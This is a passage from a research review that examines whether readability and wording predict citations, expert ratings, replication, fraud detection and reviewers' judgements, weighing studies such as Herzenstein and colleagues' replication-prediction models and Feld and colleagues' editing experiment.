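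All of these studies except McCannon's used abstracts. Lu, Bu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Linguistic Complexity and Scientific Impact*, used the full texts of 36,400 biology papers and 1,797 psychology papers from the open-access publisher PLoS. They split the papers into the most-cited 1 per cent, the next 9 per cent and the rest, and compared the groups on twelve measures, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. In biology, most measures showed statistically significant differences, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But with tens of thousands of papers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. For example, the groups differed by no more than 0.05 clauses per sentence. Lu and colleagues concluded that the differences had no practical importance, and thought the same of Sienkiewicz and Altmann's results. Their psychology data are much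 weaker evidence, because the most-cited group contained only 17 papers.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from mixing fields. Suppose molecular biology abstracts average a Flesch score of 10 and 40 citations, while mathematics abstracts average a score of 30 and 10 citations. Even if easier papers were cited more within each field, a study that pooled the two could find that harder abstracts are cited more, only because biologists use longer words and cite more. Sienkiewicz and Altmann reduced this problem by analysing each journal separately, but a journal like Science still mixes many fields.

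Readability formulas also combine sentence length and vocabulary, which can have opposite relationships with citations. The most-cited NeurIPS abstracts had about 1.2 fewer words per sentence than the least-cited ones, which accounts for more than half of their small advantage on the Flesch score. But they were rated slightly harder to read by three formulas that depend mostly or entirely on vocabulary, so they seem to use slightly more difficult words. Two researchers could therefore get opposite results from the same papers by using different formulas.

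Technical words might attract citations directly, because researchers search for them. This would matter more in abstracts, which have to summarize a whole paper in a couple of hundred words, than in full texts. That difference could help explain why Lu and colleagues found so little.

Differences between journals or conferences can be larger than differences within them. Vainshtein and colleagues also calculated readability scores for full papers from prestigious and obscure computer science conferences. The average Flesch score was 43 at the prestigious conferences and 33 at the obscure ones. Given one paper from each group, a program that used only readability scores would rank the prestigious one higher about 67 per cent of the time. Vainshtein and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors struggle to write simply. The authors' first languages might matter too. Vainshtein and colleagues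 still concluded that readability was not a good measure of a paper's quality, and the gap nearly disappeared when they compared one specific prestigious conference with one specific obscure one.

Well-known authors may also get more citations because of their reputations, and write more readable papers because they have had more practice or help. The Center for Global Development's *Write Your Economics Papers More Clearly. It Pays Off in Influence* (2019) reports that McCannon's result held after adjusting for whether an author worked at an elite university or had won a Nobel prize. So fame probably doesn't explain all of the link between readability and citations in economics. Lu and colleagues did not adjust for the number of authors or their proficiency in English.

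### Readability and expert ratings

A funder might care more about how experts rate a paper than how often people cite it. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, provides a rare chance to compare expert ratings with readability across all fields. At least two specialists scored each piece of research from 1 to 4, based on its originality, significance and rigour.

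Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, measured the Flesch–Kincaid grade level of the abstracts of 99,277 journal articles from the 2021 assessment. This measure uses the same inputs as the Flesch score but converts them into a US school grade, so a higher number means a harder text. Harder abstracts tended to get higher expert scores in 9 of the 34 subject areas and lower scores in 6. The other 19 showed no statistically significant link.

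Even the statistically significant correlations were small. Abstracts that were harder to read tended to have slightly higher scores in engineering (0.07) and chemistry (0.08), and slightly lower scores in philosophy (−0.11) and modern languages (−0.16). Funders in engineering and philosophy would therefore gain little from judging work by its readability, and they would have to interpret it in opposite ways.

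These figures may understate the link, because no scores for individual papers survive. Kousha and Thelwall had to give each paper the average score of the department that submitted it, which hides any difference between a department's best and worst papers. As a check, they used 3,000 health and life science papers for which Thelwall had estimated individual scores. The correlations between these scores and grade level were still low, at most about 0.2 in agriculture and less than 0.15 in the other five areas. But Thelwall is an information scientist, so his scores are weak evidence of what medical specialists would have thought. The figures may also understate the link because departments submitted their best work, which left less variation in quality for readability to predict.

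Better data would still measure only perceived quality. Rigour is the part of the REF score closest to soundness, and a paper with seriously flawed methods could still do well on the other two parts, originality and significance.

Kousha and Thelwall also looked at citations for the same papers and found that, in several biomedical and physical science subjects, those with harder-to-read abstracts usually had slightly fewer citations. Sienkiewicz and Altmann found the opposite for older papers in most journals. Even within the sciences, the direction of the link between readability and citations doesn't seem consistent enough for a funder to use.

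### What citations measure

Researchers might cite a paper because they use its method, need a well-known example or want to disagree with it. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, get between 1.3 and 6.7 times as many citations as ordinary research articles, depending on the field, according to Kousha and Thelwall's review. That makes sense if citations measure use and attention, but it doesn't mean review articles are several times as sound.

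Replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether its finding appears again, is a more direct test. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the general science journals Nature and Science. The papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap remained after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure.

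Experts who bet on the results in advance had been fairly good at predicting which papers would fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that editors and reviewers may accept less reliable results when the results are interesting. This would be similar to the shortlist on which the worst-written proposals were the soundest, because an interesting paper could get into a top journal with weaker evidence than a dull one would need.

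The statistician Andrew Gelman and a correspondent, Carol Ting, criticised the paper in a blog post with the same title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). Gelman pointed out that the press release had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". He and Ting also objected to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable according to whether a single repeat was statistically significant. A repeat can miss that threshold by chance even when the original finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used a measure without a threshold, the size of the repeated effect relative to the original. A paper whose effect fully reappeared had about 85 fewer citations than one whose effect vanished, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

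One reader of the post wondered whether replicators had deliberately picked papers that were both famous and doubtful, which alone could create the pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they chose these three projects because the projects had objective rules for selecting studies. Another reader suggested a simpler explanation than lax reviewing, which is that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention. Papers with such results could then be cited more and fail to replicate more often even if reviewers treated every paper alike. Under either explanation, a paper's citation count would not help readers judge whether it is sound.

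Other studies make it doubtful that unreliable papers generally get more citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) describes two earlier analyses of one of the same projects, in which the papers that replicated had slightly but not significantly more citations than those that didn't. Clark and colleagues also followed 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate, and estimated that the failure reduced their citations by an average of 14 per cent, from about 24 a year to 21. Researchers seem to notice failed replications, but a funder looking at a new paper can't wait for someone to try to replicate it.

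Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, tested more aspects of soundness on a much larger sample. They used 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences to test whether highly cited papers reported their statistics more accurately and had stronger statistical evidence. They also used 190 replication attempts to test whether the findings of highly cited papers held up more often. Citations predicted all three weakly and inconsistently, and more-cited papers sometimes did worse.

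There is some evidence that sounder work gets more citations in systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living systems. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 got about 3.4 more citations on average than models that weren't reproducible, or around 30 per cent more. Reproducing a model means running it again and getting the same results, which is an easier test than repeating an experiment with new data. Researchers can also build on a model more easily if they can get it to run. Reproducible models may therefore be cited more because their descriptions are complete enough to use, which has more to do with explanatory clarity than with short words and sentences.

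### From readability to soundness

Suppose the correlation were 0.07 between readability and citations, and 0.3 between citations and soundness. The 0.3 is generous given the replication evidence. If readability were related to soundness only through citations, the correlation between readability and soundness would be 0.07 × 0.3, or about 0.02. A funder that always backed the more readable of two proposals would pick the sounder one about 51 per cent of the time.

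Readability could also be related to soundness in ways that have nothing to do with citations, and correlations this weak can't rule that out. A larger, more precise citation study would barely help. Researchers have to test this directly by comparing the wording of studies with whether their findings held up.

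## Does the wording of a study predict whether its findings hold up?

In psychology, the wording of a study is a fairly weak predictor of whether its findings will replicate. Making the prediction takes a computer, and readability scores add almost nothing to it.

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*. They collected 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics that other researchers had repeated. A repeat usually counted as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and only 42 per cent succeeded. Herzenstein and colleagues then tested whether a computer could have predicted these successes from the original text.

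### Turning a study into numbers

They separately analyzed each paper's abstract, its full text, and its account of the experiment that was later repeated, from methods to discussion. They turned each text into numbers in two main ways.

One way Herzenstein and colleagues analyzed wording was with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (here, 100). A program learned these numbers from 2,420 other academic articles, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar surroundings. "Participants" and "subjects", for example, should end up close together. They then averaged each number over all the words in a text. The averages reflect what kinds of words a study uses, but it is hard to say what any single average means.

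The other method used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates what share of a text's words are on each of its lists, which cover categories such as quantity, certainty and positive emotion. Herzenstein and colleagues added the Flesch score and some measures of how closely a text follows the typical shape of a story.

Apart from the story measures, these measures don't depend on word order, so, like the Flesch score, they can't show whether the argument makes sense.

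For comparison, Herzenstein and colleagues also gathered facts about each study other than its wording, including the number of participants, the size of the effect, the topic, and whether the original authors had helped with the replication. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) used facts of this kind, without any text, and correctly predicted 71 per cent of the outcomes in a new set of replications. Sample size and effect size helped, as did whether a study tested a simple effect or an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

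### What the text added

Herzenstein and colleagues trained a statistical model on about 80 per cent of the studies and used it to score the rest. They repeated this 10,000 times, dividing the studies at random each time. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen study that replicated higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

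| Information given to the model | AUC, using the experiment's text | AUC, using the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata alone | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Word embeddings alone | 0.703 | 0.646 |
| Word lists, Flesch score and story measures alone | 0.683 | 0.572 |
| All of these together | 0.725 | 0.666 |

The experiment's text alone predicted whether findings would hold up about as well as the metadata did, even though the metadata included the sample size and the strength of the result. But much of the information overlapped, so adding the text to the metadata raised the AUC only from 0.696 to 0.725, or about three more correct choices in every 100 pairs of studies.

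The combined model beat the metadata alone in 70 per cent of the random divisions. All ten thousand divisions reshuffle the same 299 studies, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The result also depends on the statistical method, and the main analysis used the one that performed best. In a supplement to the preprint, Herzenstein and colleagues report results for two other methods. Adding all of the experiment's text improved the predictions in 57 per cent of divisions with one method, but did not help with the other, where it improved them in 48 per cent.

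The text looked much more useful when the researchers trained the model on studies published before 2012 and tested it on newer ones. Adding the text raised the AUC from 0.673 with metadata alone to 0.820. This is closer to how such a model would be used in practice, but it is a single test on 63 studies, so much of the improvement could be due to chance.

The wording of the abstract did not improve on predictions made from the metadata alone. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because many journals have strict rules about how to write abstracts. Whatever the reason, this is a problem for busy funders who read only the summary. The many citation studies that scored only abstracts may also have examined the wrong part of the paper.

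We can convert an AUC of 0.70 into replication rates by assuming that the scores of the studies that replicated and of those that didn't follow bell curves with the same spread, and that a funder divides the studies midway between the two averages. About 57 per cent of the studies above the line would replicate, compared with 28 per cent of those below it and 42 per cent overall. That difference would be useful to a funder, but getting the scores requires a trained model and the full write-up of a finished experiment. A funder who already knew the sample size and the strength of the result would also gain much less from them.

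### Detail, praise and stories

After adjusting for the metadata, Herzenstein and colleagues also found that studies that replicated tended to use more words for quantities ("each", "more", "all"), more prepositions and more words expressing certainty. The researchers describe this writing as detailed, complex and confident. Studies that failed to replicate tended to be more abstract and to use more words about the future ("may", "might", "expected"), more "we" and "our", and more positive words ("strong", "support", "important"). They were also more likely to follow the shape of a typical story, in which tension builds towards the middle and then resolves.

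To take two invented examples, "All 40 children in the praise group solved more puzzles than the average child in the other group" has several features associated with replication, while "Our findings offer strong support for the important role that praise might play" has several associated with failure to replicate. The first also gives readers something to check, so these results are compatible with the idea that explanatory clarity is associated with soundness. But the study didn't measure explanatory clarity directly, because nobody asked readers whether they could follow what the researchers had done.

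Some of the individual links between wording and replication look fairly large. According to the coefficients that Herzenstein and colleagues report, a study with a 42 per cent chance of replicating would have about a 54 per cent chance if its use of quantity words were one standard deviation above average, and about a 32 per cent chance if its use of positive words were that far above average. These are among the strongest results, however, and the margins of error are wide. For quantity words, the chance could be from 45 to 62 per cent.

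Herzenstein and colleagues think that authors reveal, knowingly or not, their own hunches about whether a finding is real. To test this while holding the authors and their general style constant, they looked at six papers that each contained one study that replicated and one that didn't. Of 62 text features, 26 differed noticeably between the two studies, 20 of them in the same direction as in the full sample.

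Six papers are too few for a proper statistical test, as Herzenstein and colleagues acknowledge. The studies that replicated also had stronger statistical results than the others in the same paper. The authors could see those results when they wrote, so they didn't need special intuition to describe some studies more confidently than others.

Vague wording might also make a study's findings less reliable. Schmalz, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *Let's talk about language*, point out that a vague hypothesis gives researchers more freedom in how they analyse and interpret their data. If the hypothesis is that praise "improves engagement", for example, researchers can measure engagement in five ways and report only the one that improved. They are then more likely to mistake a chance result for a discovery, and the finding is less likely to replicate. If this is right, requiring researchers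 to state their hypotheses precisely before they start could improve the research.

### What the word lists are counting

The names of the word lists make these results sound more meaningful than they are. "First" is on both the list of number words, which was associated with replication, and the list of achievement words, which was associated with failure. "Positive" is on the certainty list, also associated with replication, and on the positive emotion list, associated with failure, though in a psychology paper it may only describe a correlation. Herzenstein and colleagues treat frequent use of articles ("a", "an" and "the") as a sign of vagueness, but their abstraction index counts articles as a sign of concreteness.

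Some of the word lists probably identify a study's topic rather than its style. Words about feeling were associated with failure to replicate, and the most common words on that list include "hand", "weight", "cold" and "warmth". Researchers would use these words to describe experiments on embodiment, which test whether physical sensations affect people's judgements. About 10 of the 11 studies on this topic failed to replicate, according to the preprint's supplement. Herzenstein and colleagues adjusted for topic, but in this part of the analysis they merged topics with very few successes or failures, including embodiment, into broader categories.

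The supplement lists 65 features for the experiment's text. When tested one at a time, 8 of them had a statistically significant link with replication, while chance alone would produce about 3. Some of the 8 links are therefore probably real, but it's hard to say which. Semicolon use had the largest coefficient and was linked to failed replication, but it would be a poor reason to turn down an applicant.

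### The Flesch score

The supplement also gives results for the Flesch score on its own. If a study with a 42 per cent chance of replicating had an experiment section one standard deviation easier to read than average, its chance would rise to about 44 or 45 per cent. The margin of error runs from 37 to 52 per cent, so the true effect could be zero or negative. For abstracts and full papers, the estimated effects were negative and even closer to zero.

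The two parts of the Flesch score, sentence length and word length, may have partly cancelled out. Studies that replicated had slightly longer sentences, which lowers the score, but slightly fewer long words, which raises it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Herzenstein and colleagues count longer sentences among the marks of replicable research, but this is one of their weakest results and gives applicants little reason to lengthen or shorten the sentences in a proposal.

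With only 299 studies, the test could have missed a modest link between readability and replication. Still, it is the most direct test of that link, which a funder who prefers plain English would be relying on, and it found no evidence that the link exists.

### From 299 studies to a pile of proposals

The useful part of these results is hard for a human reader to apply. Few people can judge whether a paper's use of prepositions is one standard deviation above average. The model gets its accuracy by combining many weak clues, so a reader who relies on two or three of them will do worse.

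The sample is also narrow. Of the 299 studies, 275 are from psychology and 24 from economics. Quantity words may mean something different in machine learning, where nearly every paper is full of numbers. All of the studies had also passed peer review, so the link between wording and soundness may be stronger or weaker in unscreened work. A grant proposal has no results or discussion yet, which may be where authors' confidence shows most. It also has to discuss the future, which would lower its score in the model.

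Authors could also easily imitate the pattern without changing the experiment, for example by replacing "strong support" with "more support in all groups." Herzenstein and colleagues recommend recalibrating their model as new replications appear, partly because publishing the results might change how people write.

### Earlier models and their critics

Researchers had earlier tried to predict replication from text. *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019) describes how one team trained a model on 96 studies that researchers had repeated, tested it on 317 others, and found that it did better than individual reviewers. The full paper, *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (Yang, Wu and Uzzi, 2020), found no evidence that the predictions depended on persuasive words or on words such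 as "remarkable". This seems to conflict with the later finding that studies that fail to replicate use more persuasive language, though the two teams measured persuasion differently.

The same researchers then applied the approach to psychology as a whole in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). They trained a model on the text of 388 studies with known replication outcomes and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. They concluded that experiments replicate less often than other kinds of study, and that a paper's citations are unrelated to its replicability. Nobody has repeated the studies in most of those papers, so these conclusions depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

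Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, checked the model and found 37 duplicate entries among the 388. Duplicates can inflate a model's accuracy because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data. When they rebuilt the model from the same data, the AUC fell from the published 0.74 to 0.68. But after they removed the duplicates and tuned the model themselves, it rose to 0.76, so the duplicates don't seem to explain the model's success.

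Mottelson and Kontogiorgos were more worried about what the model had learned. Across 100 papers, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the number of nouns and −0.45 with the number of named entities, such as people and places. They object that these features don't cause a study to replicate. A predictor doesn't have to be a cause, so this objection isn't decisive. But language style varies between journals and subfields, so a pattern that predicts replication in social psychology may mislead in developmental psychology.

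AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, by other critics of the model, makes the same point, noting that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the 388. The critics also cite Goodhart's law, since researchers could easily change their wording if the scores affected funding. One of the model's creators had suggested in an interview that funding agencies might find the model useful.

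### Tests on new replications

A model can do well on old replications and fail on new ones, so the results of recent large projects deserve more weight. The largest is SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the programme tried to replicate 164 papers in fields from criminology to marketing, and 49 per cent held up. Human forecasters predicted the outcomes with 76 to 78 per cent accuracy.

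Three AI systems built for the programme did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three failed to distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. This isn't a direct test of the Herzenstein model, because the systems used a mixture of information rather than wording alone, and their designers built them to predict the judgements of human experts rather than replication. But their failure is a reason to doubt that the model's accuracy on older, mostly psychological studies will carry over to other fields.

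The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that helped run SCORE, then opened the problem to the public in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Ten teams used automated methods of their choice to estimate the chance that each of 132 claims would replicate. The organisers judged them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. No team beat 0.25, the score for answering 50 per cent every time.

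The organisers then released the outcomes for the teams to train on, and the teams did much better in the second round. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. The third round used health research, and Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. Even so, the forecasts were informative. In the second round, 78 per cent of the claims in the top fifth of the teams' ratings replicated, compared with 33 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. In the third round, 61 and 29 per cent did, though that round had only 41 claims.

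Automated prediction is improving, but this is little evidence about wording. The organisers gave the teams the main statistical results along with a short statement of each claim, and a p-value or an effect size is informative however the paper is written. The drop in the third round also suggests that a model needs retraining for each new field. Researchers can use hundreds of past replications to retrain a model for psychology, but a funder of AI alignment research has nothing comparable.

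### The language of fraud

Fraud is hard to detect from an author's writing, even though it is an extreme case of unsound research and authors who invent data know they have something to hide.

*Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) compared 253 papers retracted for fraud with 253 unretracted papers. Its index of obfuscation rises with jargon and abstract language and falls with positive words and a higher Flesch readability score. The fraudulent papers scored higher on average, but they contained only about 60 more jargon words each, a small difference in a paper of several thousand words. The index also counts any word missing from the text-analysis program's general word lists as jargon, so an honest paper on an unusually technical subject would score high too.

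Herzenstein and colleagues applied the index to their 299 studies and found almost no link with ordinary failures to replicate. One reason may be that the index counts positive words as a sign of honesty, whereas in their data positive words were associated with failure to replicate.

Markowitz and Hancock had earlier studied a single author, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data for dozens of papers. In *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud* (2014), they compared 24 of his fraudulent papers with 25 genuine ones. The fraudulent papers had more words about methods, more words expressing certainty and fewer adjectives. Markowitz and Hancock could classify about 71 per cent of the papers correctly from such differences.

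In the Herzenstein data, studies that replicated tended to use more certain language and fewer adjectives. On those two features, Stapel's fabricated studies would have looked more likely to replicate than his real ones. This makes some sense, because someone who invents data can invent a clear result and has no reason to sound unsure of it.

An accuracy of 71 per cent would also be far too low for screening. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 papers are fraudulent, and a program correctly classifies 71 per cent of both the fraudulent and the honest papers. It would flag about 14 fraudulent papers and 284 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 20 of the flagged papers would be fraudulent. The researchers reached even that accuracy on one man's writing, when they already had examples of both his honest and his dishonest work.

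### Companies and borrowers

Wording seems to be a better signal in finance, where outcomes are easier to observe. Feng Li's *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (2008) scored companies' annual reports with the fog index. Companies with lower earnings had less readable reports, and among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had longer-lasting profits. Managers may be hiding bad news in long sentences, but bad news can also take more explaining, since a company closing factories and renegotiating its debts has more complicated events to report.

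Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, studied more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, a website where members of the public lend to each other. What borrowers wrote helped predict whether they would repay, even after adjusting for their credit scores. People who pleaded for help or mentioned God were more likely to default. Herzenstein and colleagues note that defaulters also tended to explain their past repeatedly.

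Borrowers on such a site mostly write alone and in a hurry, whereas researchers revise a paper for months with co-authors and reviewers, which probably removes many of the clues. Lenders also find out within a few years which of thousands of loans were repaid, so they can learn which words predict repayment and notice when a clue stops being reliable. Research funders rarely get that kind of feedback.

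### Good methods in bad reports

Medical researchers have compared how well a report describes a trial's methods with how good those methods were, which is closer to what a funder needs. Describing methods well is partly a matter of explaining them clearly, since a reader can't check a safeguard that the report doesn't mention.

Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of Reporting of Randomized Trials as a Measure of Methodologic Quality*, scored 60 reports of clinical trials on how completely they described what the researchers had done. They also rated the trials' methods, such as whether the researchers concealed from doctors which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who knew this might steer sicker patients away from the new drug and make it look better than it is. Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues concluded that trials with similar reporting scores could differ in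 important ways in their methods, and that good trials could have bad reports.

In *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, Soares and colleagues (2004) compared papers from the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American network that runs cancer trials, with the original trial protocols. Every trial had adequately concealed the treatment allocation, but only 41 per cent of the papers reported this. In 76 per cent of the trials, researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, but only 16 per cent of the papers reported the calculation.

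A reader who assumed that unreported methods were bad would have been wrong about allocation concealment in most of these papers. Complete reporting could still be informative in general. The network had strong central procedures, and every trial concealed the allocation, so the comparison can't show how often papers leave out concealment when the researchers skipped it. In less careful groups, an unreported step may be more likely to have been skipped.

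The omissions were also easy to correct because the protocols contained the missing information. A funder who can't find a safeguard in an otherwise promising proposal can ask the applicants about it, and for the document that shows it, before concluding that they forgot it.

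## Do expert reviewers rate the same work higher when it is better written?

Experts rate the same research somewhat higher after a professional editor has revised the text, at least when they read it quickly. But they may rate it lower if someone simplifies the text so much that it stops reading like research. The evidence comes from experiments that changed only the writing, so differences in the quality of the research can't explain the results.

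### Thirty papers in two versions

The most informative of these experiments is by Feld and colleagues, who offered PhD students in New Zealand free editing of their economics papers and received 30 papers from 22 students. The students had worked on each paper for eight months on average, and no journal had accepted any of the papers yet. The editors spent about six hours on each paper. One improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and another polished the sentences. The students then checked that the edited version still meant the same thing.

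Eighteen writing experts, such as copywriters and technical writers, rated the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations better written than the originals, or 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirty economists judged the papers as research. All of them had PhDs and had refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. Each read five originals and five edited papers, but never both versions of the same paper. The economists didn't know about the editing, and only 6 of the 30 guessed that the experiment was about writing.

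The economists rated the overall quality of the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points out of 10. On average, they estimated a 59 per cent chance that they would accept an original paper for a conference, and editing raised this by 8.4 percentage points. It also raised their estimate of a paper's chance of getting into a good journal by 4.1 points, from 33 per cent. They said they would be about 5 points less likely to reject an edited paper without sending it to referees, but that difference could be due to chance.

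Given the margin of error, the true effect on the quality rating could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4 standard deviations. If it is 0.2 and the ratings follow bell curves, an economist would rate a random edited paper above a random unedited one about 56 per cent of the time. This advantage is small, but the editing cost only 250 New Zealand dollars a paper.

The economists hardly seem to have noticed the better writing. Feld and colleagues also asked them to rate the writing itself, and they rated the better-written versions only 0.2 standard deviations higher, a third of the increase among the writing experts. Reviewers can't easily correct for an influence they haven't noticed, so a funder probably can't solve the problem by telling them to ignore the prose.

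Editing seemed to help the worse-written papers more, but the difference is small enough to be chance. It raised the economists' quality ratings by 0.29 standard deviations and the chance of conference acceptance by 11 percentage points among the worse-written half, compared with 0.12 and 6 among the better-written half. The writing experts' ratings show a much larger gap (1.04 compared with 0.17), but it is probably inflated because Feld and colleagues chose the worse-written half using the same experts' ratings of the originals, with three experts to a paper. A paper that happened to get three harsh judges would fall in that half, and would probably have got better ratings from three new judges without any editing.

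Two of the three researchers work for the company that did the editing, and the third, Feld, sometimes freelances as an editor, so all three had some reason to hope that editing works. But they registered their plan in advance and published their data, so selective reporting would be fairly easy to catch.

### What the editors changed

The experiment can't show which improvements mattered, because the editors made several kinds at once. Under the guideline reproduced by Feld and colleagues, they were told to check that each abstract gave the research question, how the paper answers it and the main findings, and that table titles were self-explanatory. These changes improve explanatory clarity. Other changes, such as replacing "utilize" with "use", mostly affect readability scores, and the reading level of the introductions did fall slightly, from a US school grade of 15.3 to 14.7. The editors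 were also told to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue", except where a qualification would prevent a misunderstanding. Removing hedges could make a paper more persuasive without improving its evidence.

Clearer structure probably mattered a lot, because the economists read quickly. Feld and colleagues asked them to spend about 8 minutes on each paper, and the median time they spent was 4.5. That is too little time to check a statistical analysis, but a reader who finds the main result in the first paragraph can spend the rest of the time thinking about it.

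Feld and colleagues point out that conference committees often work this way, as do some journal editors when deciding what to send to referees. A funder's first sift through many applications may be similar. But the effect might be smaller in a slow, careful review, or for experienced researchers, whose first drafts need less editing. The experiment used only student papers in one field, so it can't settle either point.

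The economists also did not rate the papers' soundness. They rated "overall quality", which can reasonably include the writing, and predicted what would happen to the paper, which depends on whether other people reward good writing. An economist could have scored an edited paper higher on every question without finding its conclusions more convincing.

### When simpler prose did worse

Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, got a result that seems to contradict this one. Armstrong suspected that obscure writing impresses academics. The inspiration was the "Dr Fox" lecture, in which an actor with a distinguished manner and an invented biography talked nonsense about game theory to 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other professionals, who found it clear and stimulating.

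Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers, trying not to change the content. He wrote an easier-to-read version of each and a harder version of two. Thirty-two management academics then read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

The easier versions averaged 3.3, compared with 4.1 for the originals. More than half of that gap came from one passage, which scored 4.6 originally and 2.9 when simplified. The harder versions scored slightly lower than the originals in both cases. The academics penalised very simple passages, which is a more accurate description of the results than Armstrong's summary that they gave higher ratings to passages that were harder to read.

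The simplest explanation for the conflict with Feld and colleagues is that Armstrong changed the text far more. He lowered the fog index, which roughly corresponds to years of schooling, by six or seven grades, from 14 to 17 in the originals to 8 to 10 in the easier versions, well below the easiest management journal. The New Zealand editors in the study by Feld and colleagues lowered the reading level by about half a grade, on a different but similar scale, so their edited papers still read like economics papers.

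Armstrong (1989), *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, proposes a threshold to explain the earlier result. Writing has to be difficult enough to seem scientific, but difficulty beyond that doesn't raise ratings. This is compatible with both experiments, because clearing up a muddled paper would help its ratings, while rewriting it for schoolchildren would hurt them. But Armstrong proposed the threshold after seeing the ratings, and four short passages are not much support for it.

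The editing also differed. Armstrong swapped hard words for easy ones, deleted adverbs and adjectives, and split long sentences in two. Textbook editors made the passage about the burned tree worse with the same kinds of changes. The New Zealand editors reorganised introductions and asked the authors when they were unsure. Armstrong's readers also saw only a conclusion, without methods or data, so they had little besides tone from which to judge competence. Feld and colleagues add that academics may have come to like plain writing more since 1980.

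If there is a threshold, academic reviewers might mistake a plain style for a lack of expertise when a funder sends them text that applicants were asked to write for a general reader. The funder could avoid this by asking for both a plain summary and a technical description, and sending reviewers the technical one.

### Imperfect English

Reviewers might also mark research down for grammatical mistakes that don't stop them understanding it. This language bias would mostly affect people writing in a second language.

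In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (2020), Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali tested this with four abstracts about speech and language research. They made a second version of each by having one person translate it into Chinese and another translate it back into English, then corrected any changes to the scientific content. The second versions contained phrases such as "development of the tone in bilingual child", which are ungrammatical but easy to follow. Researchers then rated each abstract's scientific quality on a five-point scale.

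Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found that abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings, but they call the results inconclusive. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and another 16 rated some of them. Because of a mistake in the survey, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. Only one of those two got clearly higher ratings in standard English. The planned analysis just reached statistical significance, but a direct comparison of the two versions of the same abstracts did not. The researchers also didn't test whether readers understood both versions equally well.

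The economics experiment may be better evidence on this question. Only 4 of the 22 students were native English speakers, and of everything the writing experts rated, freedom from spelling and grammar mistakes improved most. So the experiment largely tests what happens when second-language writers get professional help, although it can't separate the effect of correct grammar from that of better structure.

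People may also react to language itself, as well as to how well they understand it. *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation* describes research in which five-year-olds preferred native speakers as friends over children with foreign accents whom they understood just as well. A referee reading a typed manuscript is in a very different position, so this finding makes language bias in peer review plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

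Even a small bias would matter in a tight competition. Suppose a funder backed only the top tenth of proposals, and imperfect English lowered some applicants' scores by 0.2 standard deviations. If their research was as good as everyone else's, they would have about a 7 per cent chance of a grant instead of 10 per cent.

### Errors that careful reviewers miss

Other experimenters have done the reverse. They insert serious mistakes into a competent paper, leave the prose mostly alone, and count how many of the mistakes reviewers find.

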